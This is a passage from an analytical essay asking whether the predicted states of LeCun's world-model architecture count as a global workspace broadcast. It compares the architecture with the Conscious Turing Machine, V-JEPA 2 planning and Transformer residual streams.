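These definitions combine six demands that an engineer could meet separately:

- Several readers: more than one module receives the same content.
- Full reach: every module receives it.
- Selection: the content has won a place in the workspace over rivals.
- Return path: workspace content reaches the modules that supplied it.
- Usability: the receiving modules can work with the content in the form in which it arrives.
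- New access: a module can use content that it could not have obtained by any other route.

The table is based on each work's core statement of the theory. "Omits" means that the statement doesn't include the demand, not that it rejects it.

| Work | Several readers | Full reach | Selection | Return path | Usability | New access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baars and colleagues | States | Omits ("many") | States | States | States | Implies |
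| Dehaene and colleagues, 1998 | States | Omits | Implies | States | States | Implies |
| Dehaene and Naccache | States | Omits ("a variety") | States | Implies | Implies | Implies |
| Mashour and colleagues | States | Omits | States | Implies | Implies | Omits |
| VanRullen and Kanai | States | States ("all other") | States | Implies | States | Omits |
| Butlin and colleagues | States | States | States, in GWT-2 | States | Implies | Implies |
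| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | States | Rejects | States | States, for enough modules | States | Implies |

Selection is the best-supported requirement after the need for several readers. GWT-3 concerns "information in the workspace", and on Butlin and colleagues' account, information gets there only through selection. A system that sends everything it computes to every module would distribute information widely but have no workspace content to broadcast. Broadcast therefore depends on selection, even though Butlin and colleagues put selection in a separate indicator and one could argue from this that it belongs only to the workspace.

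"Return path" can mean two routes. Butlin and colleagues mean a path from the workspace to the input modules, which lets the workspace's current content influence what those modules process next. Baars and colleagues describe signals that go from the receivers back to the source and refresh its content. An architecture could have either route without the other. In LeCun's design, the gradient that travels from the cost module back to perception looks more like a signal from a receiver than like workspace content returning to the input modules.

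The works at most imply new access, and two of the seven omit it altogether. The fire-alarm comparison suggests it, because an alarm is useful to people whom nobody had thought to notify individually. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* comes closer by describing a workspace that lets otherwise separate modules form temporary networks. Still, none of the works in the table requires that a module have had no other route to the content. If the robot's speech module could also learn about the tipping cup from its own camera, these definitions wouldn't disqualify the broadcast for that reason. The case for new access has to come from what the theorists think a workspace is for.

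### Available and taken up

GWT-3 requires content to be available, but not necessarily used. Suppose the robot's designers connect the world model to the speech module, and the vector for the tipping cup arrives. If the speech module has never learned to relate such vectors to words, it can't use the vector, so the prediction isn't available to it in any useful sense. If the module has learned to interpret the vector but stays silent because nobody is near the table, the prediction is available, since the module would have used it if someone had been there. When the module produces a warning because of the prediction, it has taken the content up.

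Butlin and colleagues note that global broadcast arguably has two stages, selection into the workspace and uptake by the modules that receive its content, and that it is unclear which stage makes a state conscious. (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "uptake" for the opposite direction, from the modules into the workspace.) The wording of GWT-3 favours availability over uptake, as does Block's definition of access consciousness, which concerns what a system can freely use in reasoning.

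As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, Baars's early theory holds that strong activation can't by itself keep a content stably in the workspace, and that the modules receiving the content must also send back positive feedback. Baars introduced this requirement to explain why people stop noticing a repeated stimulus, such as the hum of a refrigerator. Once the content gives the receivers no new information, they stop sending feedback and the content fades from consciousness. On this version, a content could not remain in the workspace for long if no module responded to it, so a stable broadcast includes some uptake.

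This difference matters because a system can have the connections and hardly use them. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) reports a trained workspace model that barely used its broadcast. A diagram of that model would presumably have shown a workspace sending content to its modules, and only a test of what the content did inside them could reveal the problem.

A prediction that a module doesn't use on one occasion may still be available to it, since the module may not have needed it. But if changing the prediction never changes what the module computes, even in conditions where it should, there is little support for the claim that the prediction is available. LeCun's architecture has not been built, and a diagram of it can show at most that certain modules would receive a state.

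### Humans and machines

All of this assumes that a theory about human brains applies to machines. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) distinguishes two readings of global workspace theory. On the cautious reading, the theory explains which representations are conscious in healthy adult humans who can report their experiences, and has no implications for infants, bees or robots. On the ambitious reading, entering a global workspace makes a representation conscious in any system that has one, so finding a global broadcast mechanism in any system is evidence of consciousness.

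Only the ambitious reading lets anyone use the theory to ask whether LeCun's architecture could support consciousness. Under the cautious reading, an engineer could still compare the architecture with a human workspace, but a close match would not be evidence of whether the machine was conscious.

The cautious reading has better evidence, though that evidence is mixed. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the neuronal workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's causal structure. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions beforehand. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at clearly visible images. They found information about what people saw in inferior frontal cortex, which fits the workspace theory. But they detected little representation of some visible features in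 prefrontal cortex, and they generally did not find the second ignition that the theory predicted when an image disappeared. An important prediction of integrated information theory, sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, also failed.

A defender of the workspace could answer that the recordings missed some of the relevant neurons, or that people didn't attend to the moment when an image vanished. Either way, the results bear mainly on where and when a broadcast happens in the brain. Participants could see the images clearly, so the experiment didn't compare contents that reached consciousness with ones that didn't. It also didn't test whether a content must reach every process. A negative result about prefrontal cortex is a problem for the neuronal version of the theory, but an engineer can't use it to decide which of the six demands to drop.

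The ambitious reading leaves unclear how wide a range of systems must receive a broadcast for it to be global, a problem Birch takes from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. For example, it is unclear whether the network would still be global in a person who lost the ability to report verbally, or who also lost the ability to understand other minds. Birch sees no reason to require the full human set of systems, but he also thinks that if any broadcast network were enough, very simple robots would be conscious. The theory offers no principled way to choose a point between these extremes, because its evidence comes from people who have the whole network.

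Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, illustrates the problem with a very small network taken from Adrien Doerig and colleagues. Two outlying neurons connect to a small workspace whose neurons send signals back to each other, and this network meets the theory's functional criteria. Workspace theorists generally refuse to call such a network conscious. Albantakis replies that adding a minimum size merely to avoid this conclusion, without explaining why size matters, would be unscientific. She also points out that nobody has a formal definition of broadcasting that can be applied to any given system.

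Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) face the same uncertainty when they assess AI systems in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They therefore describe each theory in general terms and treat a system's features as evidence that raises or lowers a probability, so no single feature is decisive. This is sensible for estimating whether a system is conscious. But for the narrower question of whether the world model's predictions are broadcast, a probability would hide the disagreement about what "broadcast" means. Checking the architecture against each demand separately is more informative, because a design in which several modules read the predictions may still lack selection or a return path.

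## Can permanent connections carry a broadcast?

LeCun's architecture would send its predictions over permanent connections. None of the six demands rules this out, and the brain gives us a strong reason not to count it against the architecture. The permanence can still seem suspicious because "broadcast" suggests an event rather than a fixed connection between the same two modules.

### Axons and what they carry

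Suppose someone carrying a cup of coffee notices it tipping and, a second later, notices the cat by the door. According to Dehaene's version of the theory, both contents become conscious through the same population of neurons, whose axons, the long fibres that carry their signals, link distant areas of the brain. Which neurons fire, and in what pattern, changes between the cup and the cat, but the axons do not grow or retract.

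*A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2021) quotes a 2011 description by Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache that supports this reading. They describe the workspace as "globally interconnected" in such a way that only one conscious representation can be active at a time. So permanent connections are part of the mechanism, and in the theory they explain why we are conscious of the cup and the cat one at a time.

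Applying this to LeCun's architecture is an inference. Training fixes the function each module uses to read the predicted state, but the function's output still changes when the state changes. In the robot, the same connections would carry "the cup will tip" at one moment and "the cat will run" at the next. If fixed functions ruled out broadcast, fixed axons would too, and the theory would not apply to the brain, which it was invented to explain.

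Engineers who set out to build a workspace also choose its connections in advance. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* mentions several agents made from language models in which the workspace is text passed from one model call to the next, and the designers specify the communication interface. A rule against connections chosen in advance would exclude these agents regardless of how they behave.

This only answers the objection that permanent connections can't carry a broadcast. Long-range neurons can carry contents from vision, hearing or memory, whereas the world model's outgoing connections carry only what the world model has computed. That difference is real, but it concerns which sources can use the connections, and making the connections temporary wouldn't change it.

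### The Conscious Turing Machine

The theoretical computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum designed the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model that sends broadcasts and private messages over separate channels. They based its layout on Baars's theatre. The model specifies exactly which connections carry a broadcast.

*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) describes a version with an audience of 2²⁴ processors, or about 17 million. Blum and Blum chose this number to match, very roughly, the number of columns of neurons in the human cortex. Each processor has its own memory and runs its own algorithms. The stage is a buffer that holds one message at a time and does no computing. They call this buffer short-term memory, but it differs greatly from the module of that name in LeCun's design, which stores many states with their costs.

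The message, called a chunk, contains the address of the processor that made it, the time, a short phrase in the machine's inner language, and a positive or negative number for how much the phrase matters and whether it is good or bad news. On its way to the stage, a chunk also collects some information about its competitors.

At every tick of the machine's clock, each processor enters a chunk in a knockout tournament. The chunks meet in pairs, and the winner of each pair moves up one level of a binary tree. After 24 rounds one chunk is left. In each match, a chunk of strength a beats a chunk of strength b with probability a/(a + b), and the winner enters the next round with the combined strength, a + b.

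A tournament with four chunks illustrates this rule. Suppose "the cup is tipping" has strength 6, "the cat is moving" 3, "the battery is low" 1 and "the radio is on" 2. If the cup chunk meets the cat chunk first, it wins with probability 6/9 and advances with strength 9. The winner of the other match has strength 3, so the cup chunk's chance in the final is 9/12. Its overall chance is 6/9 × 9/12 = 1/2. If it had met the radio chunk first, its overall chance would have been 6/8 × 8/12, which is also 1/2. In both cases, its chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, 6 out of 12.

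Blum and Blum state this as a theorem, which holds as long as strengths add up when two chunks meet. A processor therefore gains no advantage from its place in the tree, which is important in a brain or a machine whose parts cannot move. The randomness also lets weaker chunks win occasionally.

Their example of a bad rule involves a $10 bill. Spotting it on the ground produces a chunk worth +100, and someone else picking it up produces one worth −100. If the machine calculated strength by adding these values and then taking the absolute value of the sum, the two chunks would cancel when they met, and neither the pleasure nor the disappointment would reach the stage. Adding the absolute values instead avoids this.

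The stage sends the winning chunk to all 2²⁴ processors at once, over a direct line to each. Blum and Blum say that the machine "pays conscious attention" to a chunk when every processor receives it simultaneously, and they relate this to Block's access consciousness. At ten ticks a second, a chunk takes about 2.4 seconds to get through the tournament. A tree with eight branches at each node would cut that to 0.8 seconds. A new tournament starts at every tick, so once the first has finished, the stage broadcasts a chunk at every tick.

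They illustrate the cycle with someone who can't remember an acquaintance's name at a party. One processor's question, "What's her name?", wins the stage and reaches the whole audience. A second processor responds that the two met in a neuroscience class. The broadcast of that answer prompts a third to add that she is interested in consciousness. Another suggests, wrongly, that her name begins with S. Later a processor proposes T, which leads another to "Tina", and the person remembers the name on the drive home. No one had to know in advance which processor held the answer.

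### Links between pairs

Processors can also send chunks directly to each other, over what the Blums call links. The machine starts with no links. In the 2021 version, a link forms between two processors when one has often given the other useful answers. Under the 2024 version's simpler rule, two processors become linked if their chunks are broadcast one tick apart. A link can also form as a shortcut between processors A and C when the same chunk passes from A to B and straight on to C.

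Information sent over the links is unconscious by definition, because it bypasses the stage. When the machine learns to ride a bicycle, the processors for balance, pedals and steering at first have to communicate by broadcast. As links form between them, riding becomes automatic, and the stage is free for other things until an obstacle appears.

In Blum and Blum's machine, every processor stores each chunk it has submitted and each broadcast it has received, but not everything that arrives over its links, since there could be millions of these. They conclude that the machine can only partly explain why it did something. LeCun's robot might be similarly limited, because a prediction that went only to the cost module could change the robot's path without leaving any trace that a speech module could report.

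In the Conscious Turing Machine, the broadcast uses more permanent wiring than private messages do. The lines that carry the broadcast from the stage exist from the first tick and never change, while the links that carry private messages accumulate with use. The model has no rule for deleting a link, so links are also permanent once formed, although a processor can ignore what arrives on them. Permanence therefore doesn't distinguish private messages from broadcasts in this model.

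Fixed lines from a central stage also require far fewer connections than direct links between processors. By the Blums' count, linking every processor to every other would take 2⁴⁸ links, about 280 trillion. The tournament tree and the lines out from the stage need only about 50 million in total. Any processor can reach any other through the stage if its chunk wins the tournament.

The table compares the two channels with the connections that take predicted states out of LeCun's world model.

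| | Broadcast from the stage | Link | World model's connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the content | Whichever processor won | Either of the two linked processors | The world model |
| Competition between modules to use the line | Yes | No | No |
| Receivers | All processors | One processor | The cost module, the world model itself and sometimes others |
| How the connection arises | Present from the start | Forms through use | Set by the designer |

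The world model's connections are more like the links in the Blums' machine than like a broadcast. Only one module can send anything over them, it doesn't have to win a contest first, and most of the agent doesn't receive what it sends. Several readers can get exactly the same vector, which is a point in favour of broadcast. But a processor in the Blums' machine could send one chunk down three of its links, and this would still count as unconscious communication. The robot's connections would be closer to a broadcast if they reached every module, but not if the existing ones were merely made temporary.

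The Conscious Turing Machine has its own world model, which makes the comparison more direct. In the 2021 version, one special processor models the machine and its surroundings, and tests plans there, often before the machine acts. In the 2024 version, all the processors share this work. In both versions, a prediction by the world model becomes conscious only if a chunk about it enters the tournament and wins. On this account, LeCun's planning loop, in which the world model computes states and the cost module scores them, would look like work inside one processor or between a few linked ones.

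These are consequences of definitions, and Blum and Blum are clear that their definitions don't prove that the machine is conscious. They also say that it departs from the standard workspace model in several ways. For example, all its processors receive the broadcast, which they say simplifies what happens in people, since one of the brain's two main visual pathways never becomes conscious. A workspace theorist could reject the details and still accept the useful point that a broadcast differs from a private message in its reach and in how its content comes to be sent.

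*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) proposes a workspace for groups of language-model agents and contrasts it with a shared memory, where agents learn of changes only if they keep checking. A broadcast reaches agents without their requesting it and can start new work. Permanent connections meet this standard fairly well, because the world model's state goes to the cost module without a request. LeCun's short-term memory is closer to the shared memory, because it returns information only when another module queries it.

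### The triviality objection

The argument from cortex does not show that every permanent line with changing content and several receivers carries a broadcast. By that standard, a single neuron whose axon splits to reach two others would be broadcasting, which is implausible if broadcast is supposed to explain consciousness.

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) turn this worry into a general test in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. For each theory of consciousness they discuss, they look for the smallest network with the features the theory names. Two connected neurons are enough for recurrent processing. A thermostat, modelled as one sensing neuron and one output neuron, is enough for a loop of perception and action. A competition whose winner settles into a stable exchange with its inputs needs at most seven neurons: three inputs, three competitors and possibly one that controls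 how strict the match has to be. Hardly anyone wants to call these networks conscious, so the named features can't be sufficient for consciousness.

Herzog and his co-authors mention workspace models only in passing, but the seven-neuron network closely resembles one, because it has a competition whose winner sends signals back to its sources. The tiny workspace network that Albantakis discusses, with its two outlying neurons, raises the problem for workspace theory directly.

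Herzog and colleagues argue against the reply that consciousness needs a bigger network. They describe a row of neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. It is hard to see why ten billion neurons in such a row should be any more conscious than three. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) adds that millions of neurons all doing the same thing behave like one. Requiring complexity instead of size helps little, because nine neurons in three loosely connected clusters already score highly on one proposed measure.

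A theorist could also accept that tiny networks are conscious to a tiny degree. This position faces what Doerig and colleagues call the large network argument. If fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems, and the theory has to explain why a person seems to have only one consciousness. Albantakis makes the related point that the theory has no principle for choosing among workspaces that overlap or sit inside one another. LeCun's two-level planner would raise this question in a small way, because each level has its own predicted states with their own readers.

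The theorist can instead deny that the published conditions were meant to be sufficient. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, describe their simulated workspace as a highly simplified minimal network, which they use to explain why people miss obvious but irrelevant stimuli. This is a fair defence of the simulation, but it leaves anyone assessing a machine without a list of the missing conditions.

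Naccache (2020), who has worked on the neuronal theory since 2001, is more confident and claims that the theory can answer the small network argument. An answer avoids Albantakis's charge of arbitrariness only if it identifies something that small networks lack and that is required by the theory for independent reasons.

Requiring selection and wide reach meets that standard better than requiring a minimum number of neurons. The theory needs selection because the workspace holds less than its modules produce, and wide reach because nobody can say in advance which module will be useful. These requirements exclude the splitting axon and the office temperature sensor, however many displays the sensor feeds. They might allow a very small network that has real competition and sends the winner to every part.

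That result is acceptable for the question about the robot. The small network argument is aimed at theories of consciousness, and it works because people are sure that seven neurons have no experiences. They aren't as sure that seven neurons can't broadcast, so a workspace theorist can say that a small network broadcasts on a small scale and leave open whether broadcast is enough for experience.

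### The residual stream and the Perceiver

Butlin and colleagues examined two kinds of neural network whose connections stay the same after training. They judged that both fell short, but for other reasons, which suggests that permanent connections are not a serious defect.

The first is the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. It is a stack of layers that take information from a running record called the residual stream, process it, and add the results back. The residual stream is arguably a workspace. It has fewer dimensions than the layers that write to it, and anything added at one layer is available to later layers at any position in the text. What a layer adds also depends on what the stream already contains. On this reading, the Transformer would have modules, a bottleneck, a global broadcast and possibly state-dependent attention.

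Butlin and colleagues doubt that the stream is a bottleneck, because it is as wide as the model's input. Their main objection is that information only moves forward. A component that writes to the stream at layer 10 influences layers 11 and above but receives nothing back from them. If each module belongs to one layer, the modules don't get the workspace's content back, so there is no global broadcast. If modules instead extend over many layers, nothing separates them from the stream. They conclude that the case for any of the four workspace indicators is relatively weak.

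A model that generates text has one loop outside the stack, since each word it produces becomes part of its next input. This loop carries little information, because most of what the stream held is lost when the model outputs a single word. LeCun's world model feeds back more, since it takes its full predicted state as input for the next step. The conclusion about Transformers therefore doesn't apply to it without changes, but feeding one module its own output still falls far short of returning a state to all the modules that contributed to it.

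The second design is the Perceiver, which Arthur Juliani and colleagues credited with "a functioning global workspace". It passes different kinds of input through one small internal store, and a version called Perceiver IO can also produce several kinds of output. Butlin and colleagues accept that it has a bottleneck and, arguably, specialised modules, though it can also run with a single input network. Its attention depends on its current state, but only within one task, after which the system has to be reset.

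They find no global broadcast in the Perceiver. Its input modules generally receive nothing from the store. Each trial includes a query specifying the kind of output the user wants, so only one output module acts on the store's contents. The recipient can therefore change from trial to trial, and this flexibility counts against the Perceiver. A design with permanent connections to all its output modules would have done better on the broadcast indicator.

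### Workspace-like states in fixed networks

More recently, researchers have looked for signs of a workspace inside trained networks. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported functional and structural properties associated with a global workspace in large language models, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* extends their approach to models that answer questions about images. Such a model's parameters don't change from one question to the next, so if its internal states behave in workspace-like ways, they do so over fixed connections.

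A method called a lens is used to tell what an internal state represents before the model has produced any words. Let h be the state at some middle layer, and let J be a table of the rates at which each number in the final layer changes with each number in h. A small change δh then changes the final state by roughly J δh. Averaging J over many examples gives the influence that h generally has. The lens uses this averaged J to compute Jh, treats the result as if it were a final state, and uses the model's own output stage to rank every word in its vocabulary. If "bicycle" comes near the top, the concept of a bicycle counts as readable at that layer.

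For images, they also had to subtract the average state over a set of ordinary photographs. Without this step, the same uninformative words ranked highest for almost every picture, and the name of the object ranked far below them.

According to the study, the question changes which concepts are readable. A question about colour and a question about the type of object make different parts of the same picture accessible in the language half of the model. During training, concepts become readable early, but reliable selection among them develops later. The pattern appeared in models of several families and sizes, even though their internal organisation differed.

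A model might never use a readable concept, like the block's angle in LeWorldModel. To test for use, the researchers altered the part of the state that corresponded to a concept and checked whether the answer changed. In questions that required several steps of reasoning, the change could redirect the final answer, and in other cases it influenced more than one aspect of later reasoning. Changing a whole set of related word directions generally had a stronger effect than changing one. These effects are better evidence of shared use than a count of connections, because they show that later computation depends on the content.

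The results aren't evidence that these models have a global workspace in the full sense, and the study does not claim that the models are conscious. The lens finds concepts that the model's vocabulary can express, so it could miss content that has no convenient word. Its table of rates is an average and describes small changes better than large ones. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* also points out a difficulty with looking for a workspace inside the residual stream. The rest of the model's processing uses the stream too, so a piece of information may have more than one way through. Altering a concept may then not change the answer, because the same information arrived by another route. The results also don't remove Butlin and colleagues' objection that components early in the stack get nothing back from later ones.

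They do support a distinction between having a connection and using it. The parameters of these models are fixed, but their attention mechanism recalculates for every input how much each position draws from every other. The brain may do something similar by exciting some neurons and inhibiting others, and Ryota Kanai has simulated a gated route over fixed wiring. The planner in DINO-WM also has fixed wiring, but no such gate between the prediction and its readers. Everything the world model predicts for the last step goes to the cost formula, whether it concerns the block being pushed or a patch of empty table.

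## Is the predicted state selected before it is distributed?

In workspace theory, contents compete first, and the workspace then broadcasts the winner. DINO-WM has no such competition before its cost formula. LeCun's full design has two features that could do some early selection, a configurator that adjusts perception to the task and an encoder that learns to leave things out. But during planning, the cost module reads every candidate future before the planner chooses among them, which reverses the order in workspace theory.

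### What perception leaves out

Most of what a camera picks up is irrelevant to any one task. LeCun therefore has the configurator "prime" perception by changing its parameters so that it extracts what the current task needs. He compares this with how people look for an item in a cluttered drawer or watch for fruit in a forest. To detect a simple pattern quickly, the configurator might change the weights in the encoder's early layers. To fit two parts together with screws, where the relations between objects matter, it might feed extra inputs to the later layers. In the kitchen, it could make perception track the lean of the cup and the position of the furniture and ignore the pattern on the floor tiles. This selection happens before the world model predicts anything, so its timing fits a selection that comes before distribution.

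The second kind of early selection comes from training. LeCun proposes building the world model as a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, one encoder turns a piece of input, such as part of a video, into a vector, and another does the same for what comes next. A predictor estimates the second vector from the first, and training reduces its error. If the second vector contained the position of every leaf on a tree, the predictor would keep getting the leaves wrong, so the encoder can lower the error by leaving them out. If the encoders left out everything, their vectors would be constant and the predictor would have no error, so the training also rewards vectors that carry a lot of information about their input.

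Predictability is a different standard from relevance, though. Dawid and LeCun point out that decisions usually need only the details that matter for the task, and LeCun's 2026 slides credit JEPAs with ignoring "irrelevant and unpredictable" details. But the training criteria are not tied to any task. The cat by the kitchen door is hard to predict and matters a great deal to a robot carrying coffee, while the fridge's position is easy to predict and may not matter at all. The encoder need not discard the cat entirely, because the latent variable can represent which way it runs. LeCun suggests also training the system to predict some task-relevant quantities. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, adding an output that predicts geometric properties and can, in some environments, contribute to the planning objective.

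### A filter and a contest

An encoder that has learned to ignore carpet texture ignores it whatever else is in the scene, because training has already determined what it discards. In a workspace, contents compete for entry, so whether one gets in depends on what else is present at the time. The tipping cup may enter the workspace when the kitchen is quiet but not when a glass shatters behind the robot, even though the cup is tipping just as much in both cases.

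We can therefore test for filtering or competition by adding a cat to the scene, keeping the cup's lean the same, and checking whether the information about the cup still gets through. A filter that retains both cups and cats will put both into the state vector, whereas in a competition for a small workspace, the cat can displace the cup. Because the state vector has a fixed size, a crowded scene might make the information about the cup slightly less precise, but that alone would not show that the cup and cat had competed.

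Priming is a better candidate than the learned filter because it can change from one task to the next. It also resembles the half of workspace selection in which attention amplifies what is relevant. The people who missed the gorilla while counting basketball passes were, in the ordinary sense, primed for the passes. But priming selects kinds of information rather than individual items. If the configurator sets perception to look for obstacles and spills, the cat and the cup both get through, and the configurator doesn't have to choose between them. LeCun also doesn't explain how something outside the task, such as the shattering glass, would get through a perception module set up for something else.

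The agent's single world-model "engine" has the small capacity that workspace theorists expect. It can work on only one task at a time, and LeCun concludes that the agent, like a person, can focus on only one complex task at a time; policy modules can handle several routine tasks in parallel. But LeCun's account of the configurator begins with "a task to be executed" and does not explain how that task was chosen over others or describe any competition for the engine.

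Stored entries compete when a module queries the short-term memory. LeCun's formula for the weights uses what he calls competitive normalisation, so each entry's share of the reply depends on how well the other entries match. Two entries that match a query equally well each contribute about half of the reply, and a third equally good match would reduce each share to about a third. The memory therefore selects among entries competing at the same moment before it delivers the reply, but the reply goes only to the module that sent the query.

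### Eight thousand futures for one action

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a working planner that shows what happens downstream of perception. LeCun is one of the co-authors. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then froze it, so that its parameters no longer changed. On top of it they trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, with less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. As in DINO-WM, the experimenters specify the task with a goal picture, and the planner searches by sampling. The method is called cross-entropy search, and in V-JEPA 2-AC it runs as follows:

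1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into two states. Each is a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers per cell, or about 360,000 numbers.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of zero. In the reported experiments each sequence is a single action, made up of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. A limit keeps each movement below about 13 centimetres.
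3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each candidate.
4. The cost of a candidate is the distance between its predicted state and the goal state, which the planner finds by adding up the absolute differences between their numbers.
5. The planner keeps the 10 candidates with the lowest cost and computes their mean and spread. These define a narrower distribution.
6. It draws 800 new candidates from that distribution and repeats the process, for ten rounds in all.
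7. The mean of the last distribution is the chosen plan. The arm carries out its first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

The cost formula reads 8,000 predicted states for each action the arm takes, and planning each action takes about 16 seconds on one graphics card. Picking up an object and putting it down somewhere else takes 18 actions, which require 144,000 predictions and nearly five minutes of planning. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, real arms using this method succeeded in 80% of trials that required picking up and placing a cup.

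Nothing in this procedure adapts perception to the task. The frozen encoder processes a scene the same way whether the arm is supposed to grasp a cup or move a box, and the task enters only through the goal picture, when the cost is computed. Even the switch from one intermediate goal to the next happens after a set number of steps. When Assran and colleagues trained a decoder to turn predicted states back into pictures, the pictures showed the cup moving when the gripper was closed and staying where it was when the gripper was open. They also showed the shelf in the background, so each prediction describes the whole scene without singling out the cup.

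Suppose the coffee-carrying robot replaces the arm, and its goal picture shows an upright cup on the far side of the table. If 300 of the first 800 candidate turns would tip the cup, the world model predicts 300 tipped cups and 500 upright ones, and all 800 predictions go to the cost module. By the tenth round, most of the remaining candidates are gentle turns. The cost module has read thousands of predictions by then, and the motors receive one action.

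The cost module can handle this because it scores each prediction separately and then no longer needs it. Other readers would have more difficulty. A speech module permanently connected to the world model, for example, would receive 8,000 predictions before every movement, including hundreds about spills that the robot was never going to cause. It would either warn people constantly or need a way to distinguish plans the robot was considering from plans it had adopted. Selecting predictions before distributing them solves this problem, which becomes more pressing as the designers add readers.

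The gradient method involves even less competition between plans, because the planner holds only one plan at a time and keeps revising it. The order remains the same, since the cost module still reads each version before the actor revises it.

### Judge or audience

A workspace theorist could reasonably object that any selection process has to evaluate the candidates it rejects. In the Blums' Conscious Turing Machine, every chunk already has a strength when it enters the tournament, so some process must have computed that strength. On this view, the cost module evaluates candidates as part of selection, and the fact that it reads thousands of predicted states that are then rejected doesn't show that distribution came before selection.

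The cost module, which helps select a predicted state, is also the main reader of those states and the chief reason for suspecting a broadcast. If its reading is part of the selection, the states it reads are still candidates and the broadcast has yet to happen. If it is instead a recipient of the broadcast, it has received 8,000 states that nothing had selected. It could fill both roles if the selected state were sent back to it afterwards, as a workspace's content would be, but neither LeCun's steps nor the search in V-JEPA 2-AC includes this.

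The planner also chooses among predictions that all come from one module, the world model, and differ in what the robot does. In a competition for the workspace, a representation of the cup would compete with one of the cat, or a sight with a memory, but each of the planner's predictions may include both the cup and the cat.

The planner and a workspace also select by different standards. The planner selects for the lowest cost, so "the cup will tip" loses because it is bad news. In a workspace, bad news is often a strong candidate. The fire alarm in Baars's comparison exists to spread bad news, and in the Blums' machine bad news competes on equal terms with good news. A module that received only the planner's winners would receive a prediction of a spill only if the search had failed to find a plan that avoided it.

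### Does the winning plan count as the content?

Defenders of a workspace reading still have a good reply. The brain also does a great deal of unconscious work that never reaches the workspace, so evaluating the 8,000 candidates might count as preparation. Only the winning plan and its predicted outcome would then be the workspace's content, and selection would come before distribution, as global workspace theory requires.

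In V-JEPA 2-AC, however, the outcome of the chosen plan may never have been predicted. The planner returns the mean of the last distribution, which need not be any of the plans that the world model tried. Suppose a chair is in the robot's way and the two best plans steer 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right. Their mean is straight ahead, into the chair. Further rounds would usually settle on one side, and Assran and colleagues found that the cost they mapped for a simple reaching task was fairly smooth, with its lowest point near the correct action. When the ten best candidates are nearly identical, their mean should lead to nearly the same state as they do. Still, the agent contains no vector that represents the outcome of the plan it adopted.

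Other planners of this type differ in whether they return an action sequence that has been scored. The procedure in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) and the one that Maes and colleagues use for LeWorldModel also return the mean. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) comes closer to returning a scored sequence, because it includes the current mean among the candidates in every round, but it updates the mean once more after the last scoring and returns the updated version. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) takes its action from the best sequence, whose outcome the world model has predicted and the cost formula has scored.

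| Planner | Plans per round | Rounds | Plans scored in total | Kept each round | Source of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assran and colleagues | 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 10 | Mean of the last distribution |
| Maes and colleagues | 300 | 30 | 9,000 | 30 | Mean of the last distribution |
| *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* | 300 | 15 | 4,500 | 10 | Best sequence |

In LeCun's own design, latent variables can give one plan many predicted outcomes. If the cat can do one of two things at each of five steps, a single plan leads to 2⁵ = 32 possible series of states. LeCun suggests choosing the plan with the lowest average cost, or one that also keeps the variation in cost small, and trimming the set of futures when it grows too large. A workspace would need one coherent content, but no step in the planning episode picks one of the chosen plan's futures, of which there may be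 up to 32.

Even when the winning plan has a single predicted outcome, few modules receive that prediction. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the arm's controller gets the seven numbers of the chosen action, and no module gets the predicted state. The next search restarts from a mean of zero, so the previous plan influences it only through the new camera image. In LeCun's full architecture, the motors also get only actions. The policy module is the clearest recipient of a winning prediction, which it gets while learning from the search, and the short-term memory may also store the prediction.

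Two-level planning is another case of selection followed by delivery, because the upper level selects its best plan before passing any conditions to the lower level. This is the order that workspace theory requires, but the lower level receives only the conditions and none of the upper level's predicted states. LeCun adds that optimising both levels jointly would be better, in which case the upper level's selection would no longer come first.

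A designer could correct the order with little extra computation. After the search, the world model would run once more on the chosen plan, adding one prediction to the 8,000, and the resulting state would go out over separate connections that carried nothing else. The speech module could then safely read that state, since any spill in it would be an expected result of the plan the robot had adopted.

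## Does the predicted state reach every module, including its sources?

Running the world model once more on the chosen plan would produce one prediction worth distributing. To meet GWT-3, Butlin and colleagues' broadcast condition, that prediction would have to reach every module, including those that supplied its information. In LeCun's design, five of the six modules contribute to a prediction. The table compares what each module contributes with what it gets back.

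| Module | Contribution to a prediction | Does it get the full predicted state? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The current state, from which the prediction starts | LeCun describes no such connection |
| Actor | Proposed actions and values of the latent variables | Only its policy module does |
| Short-term memory | Earlier states, in reply to queries | Probably, as stored entries |
| Configurator | Settings for the world model | LeCun does not specify |
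| World model | The computation, and the previous predicted state | Yes |
| Cost module | None of the content | Yes |

In LeCun's description, only the world model certainly both contributes to the content of a prediction and receives the full predicted state.

### Perception and the configurator

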